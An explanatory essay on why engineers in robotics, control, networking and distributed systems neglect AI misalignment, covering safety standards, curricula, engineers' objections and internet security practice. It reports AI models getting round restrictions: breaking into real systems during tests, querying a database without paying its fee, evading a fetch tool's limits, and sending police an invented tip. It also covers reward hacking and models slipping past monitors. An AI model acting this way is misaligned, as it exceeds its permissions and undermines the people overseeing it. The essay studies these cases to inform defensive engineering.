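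ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. It covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which includes unintended behaviour judged against the design intent. Suppose a car's planning software, trained to shorten journeys, learns to pass very close to cyclists. This is a malfunction if the design intent is what the developers wanted, but not if it is the score they trained the software to maximise. The industry has mostly applied the standard to faults, and wrote another one for hazards that can arise without a fault.

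ISO 21448 is the safety standard that comes closest to covering misalignment. It deals with hazards that arise because a car's specification or performance is inadequate. A 2018 crash in Arizona shows why it was needed, because an Uber test car killed a pedestrian without any part having to break. The car detected her more than five seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. The designers had also built in a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

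Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle. They classify driving situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, and try to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups. This process would clearly cover the car that passes close to cyclists, but it encourages engineers to fix situations one at a time. They might add a minimum distance from cyclists without changing the reward, and the software could then start passing close to people on scooters.

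UL 4600 covers autonomous products that work without human supervision, mainly self-driving vehicles. A product's developers must write a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists many things to consider, including problems with machine learning. Developers also track measurements that would show if an assumption in the argument is false. For a self-driving car, one assumption might be that the software never drives closer to people to save time. A safety case suits misalignment well because the team must write down why it believes the system will behave as intended. But a team that has never thought about unintended aims could leave that assumption out, and the assessor would have to notice the omission.

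ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, protects people without needing to understand the robot's aims. The 2025 edition adds detailed rules for robots that share space with workers, including a method that keeps a minimum distance between them. Suppose a worker walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards her at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop. In that half second she covers 0.8 metres, while the arm covers 0.1 metres before braking and about 0.2 while braking. The system must therefore start to react when she is at least 1.1 metres away, plus a margin for measurement errors.

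The protection fails if the model can change the settings. If it could write to the safety controller, it might reduce the 1.1 metres to 0.5 and move more parcels. The 2025 edition adds requirements on cybersecurity where it affects safety, aimed mainly at outside intruders. The same barriers would keep out the robot's own planning software, provided that the engineers think of it as a possible intruder.

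The IEEE 7000 series is the only group here that covers much more than injury. IEEE 7000 itself, published in 2021, describes a process for finding out what matters to the people affected by a system and turning their answers into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. A team that followed it in the warehouse would consult customers, and one of them might well mention vases. The team would then have a requirement that every parcel leaves on time, and would have it before anyone wrote the reward. As with preference learning, this depends on somebody raising the point.

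Two other standards in the series would help later. IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency for autonomous systems, and at one of the higher levels a user can ask what the system would do in a given situation. A supervisor could ask the robot what it would do with a fragile parcel, although its answer might not match its behaviour. IEEE 7009, published in 2024, covers fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. However, a fail-safe has to be triggered, and a robot moving 180 parcels an hour with no apparent fault does not trigger it.

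## What are engineering students taught about misalignment?

Most engineering students have to learn some professional ethics, but the main standards for their degrees neither mention misalignment nor require anyone to teach it. Some students do learn ideas that would help with the abandoned vases, usually in lectures on scheduling unrelated to AI.

### What degrees must include

ABET, the main US accreditor of engineering degrees, requires every graduate to have seven abilities (*Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs*, 2025). One is designing things with "consideration of public health, safety, and welfare", and another is recognising ethical responsibilities and making informed judgments about them. An accredited robotics degree therefore has to cover ethics in some form, but a department could do that using only cases about bridge collapses and bribery, without mentioning AI misalignment.

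ABET adds requirements for particular subjects. Chemical engineering students must study the hazards of the processes they design, and civil engineering students must apply a code of ethics to dilemmas. The robotics requirements cover mathematics, mechanics, circuits, control systems and computing, but not hazards or ethics. Control engineering has no separate requirements, so its students usually come under those for electrical or mechanical engineering, which are also purely technical. Software engineering students must at least learn both verification and validation, whereas the warehouse teams had done only verification.

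ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) require computer science degrees to cover ethics and the effects of computing on society, but require only "exposure" to networking and distributed computing.

| Standard | Required ethics | Required teaching on AI risk | Misalignment named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABET, engineering | Yes | None | No |
| ABET, computing | Yes | None yet | No |
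| CS2023 guidelines | Yes, 18 hours | Part of 3 hours on AI's uses and effects | No |
| AHEP (UK) | Yes | None | No |

CSAB, which represents computing societies within ABET, lists two relevant proposals in its *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026). Under the first, degrees with AI or machine learning in their titles would have to cover "secure, ethical, and responsible AI". ABET's computing delegates were due to vote on it on November 6, 2026. The 2025 draft said "Ethics and responsible AI", and adding "secure" gives lecturers a better reason to discuss agents that get round restrictions. But most people in the four fields don't take a degree with AI in its title.

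The second proposal would require every accredited computing degree to include "the responsible use of artificial intelligence". The requirement is listed under the techniques and tools of computing practice, so a class on checking AI-written code would probably meet it. CSAB expects a final decision in fall 2027.

Britain's standard is the Engineering Council's *Accreditation of Higher Education Programmes* (AHEP). It requires students to analyse ethical concerns, manage risks and take a proportionate approach to security. Misalignment could come under any of these, although AHEP defines security as freedom from harm by "deliberate, unwanted, hostile or malicious acts". This definition fits an intruder better than an AI agent that uses an old maintenance account to clear network congestion.

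The current edition of AHEP dates from August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Universities had until August 2024 to adopt its learning outcomes, according to the Engineering Council, and the IET's *Academic Accreditation Information Pack 2026-27* still follows it. The Engineering Council added AI to its ethical principles in 2026, but British degrees don't have to reflect that yet. The 2020 edition added security as an explicit outcome, so the standard can expand to cover new kinds of risk, though slowly.

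Accreditation also leaves out many people. Several leading US computer science departments don't seek it, and ABET doesn't accredit doctoral programs, where most researchers train.

### The model curriculum for computer science

Departments that ignore accreditation may still consult *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024), known as CS2023, in which the professional societies ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI set out what a computer science degree should contain. It recommends 270 hours of core teaching for every student, including 18 on society, ethics and the profession and 12 on AI. Three of the AI hours cover its applications and social impact.

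Those 3 hours include the topic in the AI core closest to misalignment, "how to deal with underspecified or ill-posed problems", which a lecturer could easily illustrate with a robot rewarded for each parcel. The core also covers human oversight, the shortcomings of language models, and the "unintended consequences" of biased data and evaluation. But the topics are so broad that a lecturer who thinks of AI risk as unfair hiring software can fill the time with that.

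The guidelines make most of the technical background for misalignment optional. Every student should learn that reinforcement learning exists, but could follow the guidelines without ever writing a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning is outside the core, as is the whole unit on robotics, which includes "human oversight and control".

CS2023 also suggests how to organize the material into courses, which gives a rough idea of what a normal course was meant to look like.

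| Suggested course | Total hours | Hours set aside for society and ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 38 | 4 |
| Robotics | 42 | 3 |
| Networking, introductory | 42 | 1 |
| Networking, advanced | 42 | 2 |

The two hours in the advanced networking course cover privacy, security and sustainability. Amruth Kumar, who co-chaired CS2023, said in IT Brew's *Why Prof Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics unavoidable in computer science* (2024) that graduates can no longer tell themselves "This is not my job", and that the team had tried to give every subject area its own ethics unit. Networking and distributed computing did not get one, although both chapters refer readers to the general unit.

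Distributed computing makes up for this. CS2023 calls for every student to learn about starvation, in which a system keeps postponing one job in favour of others, and to express safety and liveness requirements using "always" and "eventually". Somebody needs these concepts to notice that the vases never leave the warehouse. Students who specialise may also study safety and liveness when other parties are "hostile or buggy". So a distributed systems graduate could be better prepared for this kind of misalignment than a robotics graduate, even without having heard the term.

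Individual lecturers can go well beyond the guidelines. At Berkeley, Anca Dragan's course *Algorithmic Human-Robot Interaction* taught students how robots can infer objectives from people. Martin Kleppmann's lecture notes on distributed systems at Cambridge introduce Byzantine faults, such as computers sending false messages, near the start, but present them as faults to tolerate rather than as machines with the wrong aim. Both courses are well known and have public materials, so they are a poor guide to the typical course.

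The SIGCOMM Education Workshop's *Networking Education for the AI Generation* (2026) invited papers on AI lab assistants, exams that still work when students have chatbots, responsible AI practices, and courses that connect networks with policy and censorship. Misalignment wasn't among the suggested topics, but the organisers also asked for ways to teach networks with AI built in, and a lecturer could discuss misalignment there.

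### Spotting a problem when someone asks

*Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics* reports a small test of first-year doctoral students. Researchers at the University of Genoa invited 29 students, and 21 agreed to take part. According to the paper's text, only three had any training in ethics, although its table marks four.

The students read an interactive story about a drone engineer who joins a rescue after an earthquake. At certain points they had to say whether they saw an ethical concern and, if so, explain it. Their choices determined which scenes they reached, so some scenes had few readers.

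| Scene | Saw an ethical concern |
|---|---|
| A company that funds the drones presses for their use in real rescues before they are ready | 20 of 21 |
| The rescue commander asks about failures, and the engineer has little experience of water landings | 9 of 13 |
| The engineer forgot the spare generators and might borrow one from the firefighters | 2 of 5 |
| Drones may film victims, and the engineer wants to publicise the work | 19 of 21 |

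The second scene is the most relevant to misalignment because it is about risk under uncertainty. The result was nine of 13, but with so few students the true rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent. Only three clearly understood the main difficulty, that nobody had enough information to make a good decision. Those three disagreed about what to do next. One thought the commander couldn't decide well, another left the decision to him, and the third would have used the drones if they might save lives.

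Two of the four who saw no problem said it was enough to tell the commander the pros and cons. An engineer with this attitude might disclose that an agent had bypassed a restriction in three test runs and see no need to do anything more.

The students' answers make the high scores less impressive. In the first scene, 20 students mentioned safety but only four mentioned pressure from the company. In the last, ten of the 19 who saw a concern said that civilian privacy must be protected, which was already stated in the scene.

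The question itself may also have skewed the results. Before the story began, the students read an explanation of what an ethical issue is, and the researchers acknowledge that using the word "ethical" may have prompted some answers. Every scene was designed to contain an ethical issue, so a student who always answered yes would have got full marks. Including a few scenes without an ethical issue would have shown whether students were doing this.

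At work, nobody asks an engineer whether there is a problem, so she has to look for one herself. Her chance of noticing a problem is the chance that she looks multiplied by the chance that she recognises what she sees. If she recognises 95 percent of problems when asked, but looks only one time in ten, she will notice about 10 percent of them. Teaching that improves recognition can barely raise this figure, because recognition is already close to its maximum.

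Experts can also miss what they aren't looking for. In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans, and 20 of them missed a picture of a gorilla inserted in the scans. Researchers could run a comparable test on roboticists by giving them a week of warehouse logs that show robots breaking vases, asking how to raise throughput, and counting how many mention the breakages.

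### Does concern for the public fade?

Engineering education might even make students less inclined to look. The sociologist Erin Cech followed more than 300 engineering students at four US colleges from their first year until after graduation. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), she tracked how much importance they gave to four things:

- professional and ethical responsibilities
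- understanding the consequences of technology
- understanding how people use machines
- social consciousness

All four declined during the students' education. Students' views were also related to how much their programmes emphasised such matters, so Cech thought departments could do something about the decline.

Of the four, understanding the consequences of technology is the most relevant to misalignment. A student who loses interest in it has less reason to ask what a robot will do to earn its reward. The study doesn't prove that engineering courses were the cause, because people may become more pragmatic about work during those years whatever they study. Her students also started college in the early 2000s, when hardly any of them would have expected to work with an AI agent.

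Later evidence is less discouraging. Between 2012 and 2014, Angela Bielefeldt and Nathan Canney surveyed civil, environmental and mechanical engineering students at five institutions about social responsibility, meaning a sense that engineers should use their profession to help people. Their results, published in 2016, showed that this sense didn't change significantly in 57 percent of the students, declined in 23 percent and rose in 20 percent.

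Overall, there was almost no change. Students whose scores fell had tended to start with higher scores, and some of the fall may be a statistical effect, since people who happen to give unusually high answers once usually give lower ones next time. These students were also less likely to say that their courses had affected their views, and more likely to have cut back on volunteering. The two studies used different questions and followed students for different lengths of time, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that a general loss of concern is possible but far from inevitable.

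Neither study measured what students know about misalignment, and concern for the public isn't a substitute for that knowledge. A student who cares about other people could still build the robot that skips vases, because a parcel count doesn't look like a harmful goal.

### A separate course, a module or an exercise

A department could teach misalignment in an ethics course, in a module of a technical course, or through an exercise in which the objective is wrong. These approaches teach different things, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

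According to CS2023, a curriculum that covers ethics only in a dedicated course would go against the spirit of its recommendations and could leave students with the mistaken idea that technical work has no ethical side. This concern is plausible, because a student who learns about AI risk in a separate course may not think of it while tuning a controller.

In the best-known evidence, however, seminars separate from the standard curriculum were more successful than ethics embedded in existing courses. Alison Antes and colleagues combined 26 evaluations of ethics teaching in the sciences in 2009 and found a modest overall effect. Programmes also did better if they were interactive and used real cases.

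That finding may not apply to misalignment. Much of the teaching was about research conduct, such as handling data honestly, which students can learn separately from any technical subject. Universities were not randomly assigned to an approach, so the separate seminars may also have had more time or keener teachers. The outcomes were mostly answers on tests of ethical judgment, which have the same weakness as the Genoa scenes because students know what the test is about.

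CS2023 gives a good reason to teach some ethics separately. It points out that nobody expects students to prove a theorem by induction before they have taken discrete mathematics, yet departments often expect ethical analysis from students who have never studied it. It also accepts that methods of ethical analysis are hard to teach inside technical courses. A short separate introduction, followed by modules that apply it, would address both problems.

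Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto compared students whose course included ethics modules with students in a course without them (*Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses*, 2022). The modules increased students' interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with it. These results are self-reported, and confidence can rise without skill. Still, a few hours seem to be enough to change attitudes, which matters because lecturers in networking or control are unlikely to give up more time in a crowded course.

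An exercise could teach students to notice misalignment without being told it is there. In a scheduling class, a lecturer could give students a simulated warehouse with four sturdy parcels, which take 20 seconds each, and one fragile parcel, which takes 50, and ask them to minimise the average completion time. If the fragile parcel goes first, the parcels finish after 50, 70, 90, 110 and 130 seconds, an average of 90. If it goes last, they finish after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 130 seconds, an average of 66.

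Shortest job first is the textbook answer, and it is optimal for a fixed batch. The lecturer then keeps adding sturdy parcels. The students' programs still produce good averages for finished parcels while the fragile one waits forever. Only students who check the longest wait, or count the parcels left on the shelf, will notice. The lecturer can then explain that a trained model might learn the same trick on its own, and introduce the word "misalignment".

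A similar problem arises in control engineering when the design objective leaves out effort. For a motor that corrects position errors, the best gain (its speed divided by the error) rises as the designer puts less weight on effort. With a weight of 9 on error and 1 on effort, the gain is 3, so an error of 10 centimetres produces a speed of 0.3 metres per second. If the weight on effort is only 0.01, the gain is 30 and the speed is 3 metres per second. A student told to minimise only error has no reason to stop raising the gain, because every increase improves the score in simulation. On a real motor, the command would soon exceed what the hardware can do.

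Nobody seems to have published a trial of whether exercises like these make students notice misalignment later. The nearest evidence comes from error management training, in which people learn a task by exploring it and treating their mistakes as useful. Nina Keith and Michael Frese combined 24 studies of it in 2008 and found an average benefit of 0.44 standard deviations, enough to put a typical trainee ahead of about 67 percent of the comparison group. The benefit was larger on tasks unlike the ones in training, which is encouraging because students will later meet badly chosen objectives in systems unlike those in the exercises. But most of the studies taught skills such as using software, where mistakes are usually obvious, while in the warehouse example the average time still looks good when the objective is wrong.

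Exercises of this kind also show only what happens when the stated objective is wrong, and leave out goal misgeneralisation, where the reward is correct. To study that, students could train a simulated robot at the site with the broken lift and then move it to one where the lift works. If the robot still ignored the fragile parcels, correcting the reward wouldn't help, and the students would have to ask what else their training site had in common with the one they wanted.

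## Why do many engineers not engage, and are they right?

Most engineers in the four fields have good reasons not to do research on misalignment, but those reasons are much weaker justifications for not knowing about it. Nobody seems to have asked these engineers why they don't engage. They could reasonably answer that whoever assembles the finished system is responsible for the problem, that safety engineering already covers the danger, that misalignment is too vague or remote to act on, or that other problems matter more.

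### Relying on the integrator

A company that makes motor controllers may sell the same one for warehouse arms, hospital beds and car washes. Its engineers don't know what software will send the commands, let alone what reward it was trained on. If they tried to guard against every aim that software might have, they would add limits that most customers don't need and still miss some that matter. The integrator, the firm that puts the parts together, knows the task, the site and the people nearby. Engineers divide the work this way on most complicated things, which lets someone be very good at motors without understanding language models.

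But the integrator relies on other people too. In the warehouse, the integrator may assume the model's developer dealt with odd behaviour during training. The developer may assume the integrator will restrict what the model can reach, and the network team may assume that whoever wrote the handling manual also enforces it. Each assumption is reasonable, but together they leave nobody checking the shelves. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s.

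Something like this happened in Anthropic's security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic's models got into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts four such incidents, all in tests that the same partner had built. The instructions told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but whoever wrote them was relying on somebody else's network settings, which were wrong.

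Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on that one layer of defence. It now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still works as an instruction if the network team has made a mistake.

Not every component engineer has to study the final use. ISO 26262, the standard on faults in cars' electronics, lets a supplier develop a part without knowing which car it is for, if the supplier writes down its assumptions about the car and the carmaker checks them. The motor company could likewise state that its speed limits protect people only if the planning software can't change them. That takes one sentence, but an engineer who has never heard of software getting round a restriction probably wouldn't think to write it.

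### When do a system's aims stop mattering?

Safety engineers can fairly reply that they have always worked with machines they don't fully trust. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. An older model, the Therac-20, had some of the same software faults, but it also had separate protective circuits, so the worst result was a blown fuse. Those circuits worked regardless of why the software had turned on the beam, so they would have worked equally well against software with the wrong aim.

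Limiting a system's actions makes its aims irrelevant if four conditions hold:

1. Engineers can describe the harm in terms of something they can measure.
2. The system can't change the limit, fool the sensor or find another route.
3. Actions that are harmless one at a time are also harmless in bulk.
4. Doing nothing is safe.

A device that stops a robot arm when someone comes close can meet all four conditions. The example of the abandoned vases fails the fourth. The third is easy to overlook. For example, the warehouse might let the language model write off a lost parcel without approval if it is worth less than $50, which seems sensible to an engineer who expects only accidental errors. But a model rewarded for a short backlog could write off 1,000 parcels a day, each within the limit, at a cost of nearly $50,000. An engineer who had considered that the model might aim for a short backlog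 would also have capped the daily total.

A system's aims also affect how often it tests the limits placed on it. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If a random fault produces one such command a month, the engineer can expect about 83 years between failures. A model that can't finish its job and tries 100 different workarounds a day would get one past the monitor in about ten days. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of getting through, and a model that learned from its failures might be quicker.

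The argument from existing safety engineering is strong for physical hazards with an independent safeguard, and weaker for software agents that have many routes to harm. Writing about its own incidents, Anthropic says that containment and monitoring catch dangerous actions but don't address why the model took them. An engineer who only needs to keep a worker's hand out of a gripper may not need to know why a model acted as it did.

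### Too vague or too remote

*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) describes misalignment as dangerous but too vague to act on. It asks why AI practitioners aren't scared and concludes that they are "either oblivious to the AI-alignment problem or do not seem to care", but it gives no data on what practitioners think. Shashua co-founded Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, so the paper comes from a field close to robotics.

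Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offer two explanations for engineers' indifference. First, the usual worry assumes a very advanced machine intelligence, and nobody can say when that will arrive. Second, the literature mixes up different things. If misalignment means any catastrophe that a designer didn't want, then self-driving cars that work perfectly but cause unrest by putting drivers out of work are misaligned, and so is the combustion engine, because of climate change. They call a theory without boundaries vacuous, and an engineer can't do much with a definition under which all technology is misaligned.

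But they also describe a failure that would count under almost any definition. In their example, a company rewards its self-driving cars for avoiding accidents, keeping to the speed limit and moving smoothly. One day all the cars stop. When the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive along the highway at exactly the speed limit. They score almost perfectly while carrying nobody, because the reward didn't include carrying passengers.

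To separate such cases from side effects, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reserve the term "strategic" misalignment for a system that changes the world in unwanted ways while learning to raise its reward. They propose training the system in a simulator and having a person judge random recordings of the result. If at least a share δ of the recordings is unacceptable, the chance that *n* of them all look fine is at most

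(1 − δ)^*n*.

With δ = 0.01 and *n* = 300, this is about 0.049. A robotics team whose reviewer approves 300 recordings in a row can therefore be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 100 is unacceptable. Reviewing 300 recordings is a well-defined task that most teams could manage.

It works only if the reviewer can see the problem, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge, and recordings of the loading bay wouldn't show the vases. Their definition has another gap. If a system behaves well in the simulator and causes harm outside it, they classify the harm as a side effect or misuse, not as an AI problem. A robot that learned to skip fragile parcels because the simulated lift was broken would therefore count as safe, even if it kept skipping them in a real warehouse where the lift worked. Excluding such harms makes the theory easier to use, but engineers still need to worry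 about them.

The paper also concludes that training a system by trial and error in the real world is categorically unsafe, even with 2020 technology. Overall, it gives better reasons to define misalignment carefully than to ignore it.

Minor cases of misalignment are now hard to dismiss as a remote concern. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites and servers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes many of the details.

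| What Claude did | What made it possible |
|---|---|
| Ran commands on a university's server | A script on the server returned any file on request, including its own flawed code |
| Sent police an invented tip about a murder | The instructions did not rule out submitting forms |
| Queried a state agency's database without paying the fee | The public dashboard exposed a working access token |
| Got round limits on its tool for fetching web pages | The limits did not stop it using link-shortening services |

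Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task. Engineers can identify the action, the restriction and the weak point in each case without a theory of human values, which is a good answer to the complaint about vagueness. The cases also support the previous argument, since competent security engineering would have prevented at least two of the four.

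Not every case is clearly misalignment. The police tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. The model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description. Anthropic thinks it was just producing example content. The developers didn't want it to do this, but their list of prohibited actions, which included making purchases, didn't rule it out. The unpaid query is stronger evidence of misalignment because the fee was an explicit restriction.

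It is also hard to tell from the report how often such incidents happen. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that it gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected, and that Anthropic hadn't finished its review. The company's other figures vary widely. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute. That is 21 percent, though with so few runs the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. Yet when Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, it found the four break-ins from its partner's tests and nothing else as severe.

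The UK institute had given the model a hacking task, internet access and no cyber safeguards, whereas only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to warrant a closer look. Automated searches can also miss things, and an earlier one missed a set of transcripts containing one of the four break-ins. An engineer can therefore judge her own risk by which conditions her system resembles. An agent with a difficult task, broad access and weak safeguards is closer to the 43 runs.

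Engineers can still reasonably argue that catastrophe is remote. Anthropic says the October cases had minimal impact. It also reports that in the four break-ins the models did nothing beyond trying to solve their assigned exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done.

### Other problems first

An engineer could accept all of this and still think that misuse, job loss and ordinary failures deserve her time first. Duncan (2026), a software engineer, makes part of this case in *Who Owns the Machines?*. He thinks the AI risk worth worrying about is cheap AI-powered hacking of brittle infrastructure, not a rogue superintelligence. He also accuses a few companies of using fear of AI to shut everyone else out of the technology.

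In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They favour a portfolio of defences in which "alignment is only one part", and call resilience the most neglected part. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. This is a good reason not to depend on alignment alone, since power grid operators can't check the training of every model that might reach their network.

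*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to that essay, argues that the urgency of progress on alignment can't be overstated. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out the beliefs behind this urgency: that AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that systems far more capable than any human will quickly follow, and that those systems will transform the world soon after they arrive. If these beliefs are right, engineers won't have decades to learn from small failures, as they did with boilers and aircraft, and a misaligned system might become impossible to correct before institutions adapt.

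The two sides disagree partly about whether AI can take over AI research. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers written by frontier agents, but plan to repeat the test as models improve. The two sides also disagree about what slow institutions would hold back. Slow institutions may delay the benefits of AI more than some of its dangers, because a new drug has to go through a clinical trial, while an agent can break into a server without anyone's approval.

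This dispute matters much less for the four fields than it might seem, because tight permissions, patched servers and pumps that staff can run by hand would help against hackers, faults and misaligned agents alike. The priorities compete mainly when someone has to choose a research career or set a budget. Even then, an engineer may have the most influence on a problem that isn't the world's biggest. An engineer who maintains a warehouse scheduler, for example, can do almost nothing about job loss, but she can decide what an agent may write to her database.

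### Doing research and knowing enough

Engineers can learn what misalignment is in an afternoon, whereas alignment research can take years and displaces other work. Division of labour is a good reason to leave the research to others, but it works badly if component engineers don't know which assumptions to pass on. Existing safety methods may make research unnecessary for a particular machine, but somebody has to know enough to check the four conditions. Engineers with other priorities are justified in spending little time on misalignment, but they can still spare an afternoon. Knowing nothing about misalignment would be justified only if the subject were too vague to learn, and the October cases are definite enough.

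Knowing about misalignment also has drawbacks. Engineers might start blaming misalignment for ordinary bugs, or add restrictions that stop useful work. The knowledge is worth having only if it changes their decisions, which it plausibly would in each field.

| Field | Decision | What an engineer who knew more might do |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | What counts as passing a test | Include impossible jobs, and pass a robot that stops and reports them |
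| Control engineering | Whether a safety filter runs during training | Check that training doesn't reward getting past the filter |
| Networking | What software inside the network may contact | Block outgoing traffic unless someone has approved it |
| Distributed systems | What an agent may write | Cap the total as well as each change, and compare records with the stock |

The robotics decision is the least obvious. A team that worries only about breakdowns may admire a robot that always finds some way to finish. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that each exercise is solvable, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. In the warehouse, a robot could do this by marking an undelivered parcel as delivered.

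For control engineers, the risk is that the model learns from the filter during training. If the model loses reward for every blocked action, training favours harmful actions that the filter doesn't catch. Anthropic modified a monitor for its training environments to avoid encouraging evasion. A control team could also keep a second filter out of training and use it only for testing.

The networking measures are old, and Anthropic has adopted several of them. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, and its internal services must verify one another's identity. An engineer who knew about misalignment would apply these measures to her own company's agents as well as to intruders. She would also have to handle complaints when the measures blocked legitimate jobs.

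Plenty of work in the four fields would stay the same if engineers paid more attention to AI misalignment. Someone who designs a gripper's gearbox or decides how much traffic a network switch can hold would make the same choices, at least until somebody lets an AI agent change the settings.

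## How could concern about misalignment spread into these fields?

Engineers have taken on outside concerns before. Protocol designers now write about security and networking researchers write about ethics, though neither group used to. Both changes took years and depended on people who could reject work and on guidance about how to address these concerns well. Concern about misalignment could spread in the same way, but reviewers have no agreed test for misalignment. Requiring engineers to state what they assume about a system's AI component might avoid this problem, because a reviewer can check the statement without knowing what goal the component is actually pursuing.

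### Security sections in internet standards

The early internet was a friendly place. Fiebig, Lichtblau and colleagues note in *SoK* (2016) that David Clark's paper on the internet's design philosophy doesn't contain the word "security". In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted much of the network.

Internet standards are published in documents called Requests for Comments (RFCs). By 1992 a standard had to include a section on security, and *Instructions to RFC Authors* (Postel, 1993) extended that requirement to all RFCs. Its own security section reads, in full, "This RFC raises no security issues (however, see Section 6)." But Section 6 explains how to write an introduction, and the rule about security is in Section 8. Postel also attached a formatting sample, an April Fools' RFC from 1990 about sending data by carrier pigeon. The sample's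 security section is more useful than his own, since it recommends encryption if the birds fly "in a tactical environment".

*Report of the IAB Security Architecture Workshop* (Bellovin, 1998) describes a March 1997 meeting at Bell Labs where 24 specialists discussed internet security. They wanted to eliminate the phrase "security issues are not discussed in this memo". Attacks were increasing, partly because people could now download ready-made tools, and attackers had moved from random university machines to routers and name servers. But protocol designers often had "neither the time nor the interest nor the training" for security work, and nobody could order the security specialists to do it for them. The group concluded that it couldn't eliminate the phrase without telling authors what to write instead.

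Atkinson (1997), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, began a fuller guide that July, but the draft expired. Six years later, Rescorla and Korver (2003) completed one under the same title. They admitted that security sections had been "relatively weak" and set out what authors must now do:

- say which attacks are out of scope, and why
- say which of the other attacks the protocol resists and which it doesn't
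- consider at least a basic list of attacks, such as eavesdropping and altering messages
- state the assumptions behind any method of proving identity

Authors should also describe the remaining risk. If they say that the protocol should run on top of another secure protocol, they have to specify what protection they expect from it. Rescorla and Korver added that the steering group that approves internet standards would generally refuse a protocol without strong authentication.

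Rescorla and Korver tried out the guidance on email. The original specification had no security section, and almost anyone could forge a sender's address. A later version added a detailed section, but they still had to write new parts on topics it left out, such as spam.

The guidance didn't guarantee sound specifications. The first standards for RPKI, a system for checking which networks may announce which internet addresses, appeared years after 2003, yet *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) traces many of RPKI's security problems to vague, conflicting or incomplete standards rather than programmers' mistakes. Unlike Postel's one line, though, a good security section gives outsiders something to check. *A Quic(k) Security Overview* (2023) describes how researchers took the security recommendations for QUIC, a protocol that carries much of the web's traffic, and looked for each one in the software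 that implements it.

Keeping the guidance up to date has also been difficult. Nir and Westerlund (2016) proposed a revision under the same title, but it expired. In *RFC 3552 additions*, Arkko and Farrell (2020) warned that any additions had to be brief because authors couldn't spend "huge amounts of time" on security text.

The IETF is now considering another compulsory section. *Guidelines for Considering Operations and Management in IETF Specifications* (Claise, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) would require designers of new protocols to explain how people will run and manage them. An author with nothing to report would have to use a set sentence and then give a reason, which Postel never required. The draft includes a checklist that an existing team of reviewers can use. The IETF's steering group had not approved the draft by early October 2026.

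Claise and colleagues also accept that designers can't foresee everything. Their example is a technique for ignoring internet routes that keep switching on and off. It sometimes cut off working destinations, so many operators left it disabled. They write that "little text written at design time would have changed the outcome". Some misalignment will likewise show up only when a system meets conditions its designers never tried.

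### A censorship study and networking's ethics rule

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report, which adapted the principles of medical research ethics to research on computers and networks. According to *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023), one advantage of the report was that researchers could apply it without becoming ethicists. But networking researchers had no widely accepted rules of their own until a dispute made the lack of them obvious.

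*Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) described a way to measure web censorship. A website's owner added a small piece of code to a page. When people visited the page, their browsers tried to load something from a site that their government might have blocked, and reported whether it loaded. This let researchers collect data from many countries without recruiting volunteers. It also meant that a person in a repressive country could unknowingly appear to be looking for banned material.

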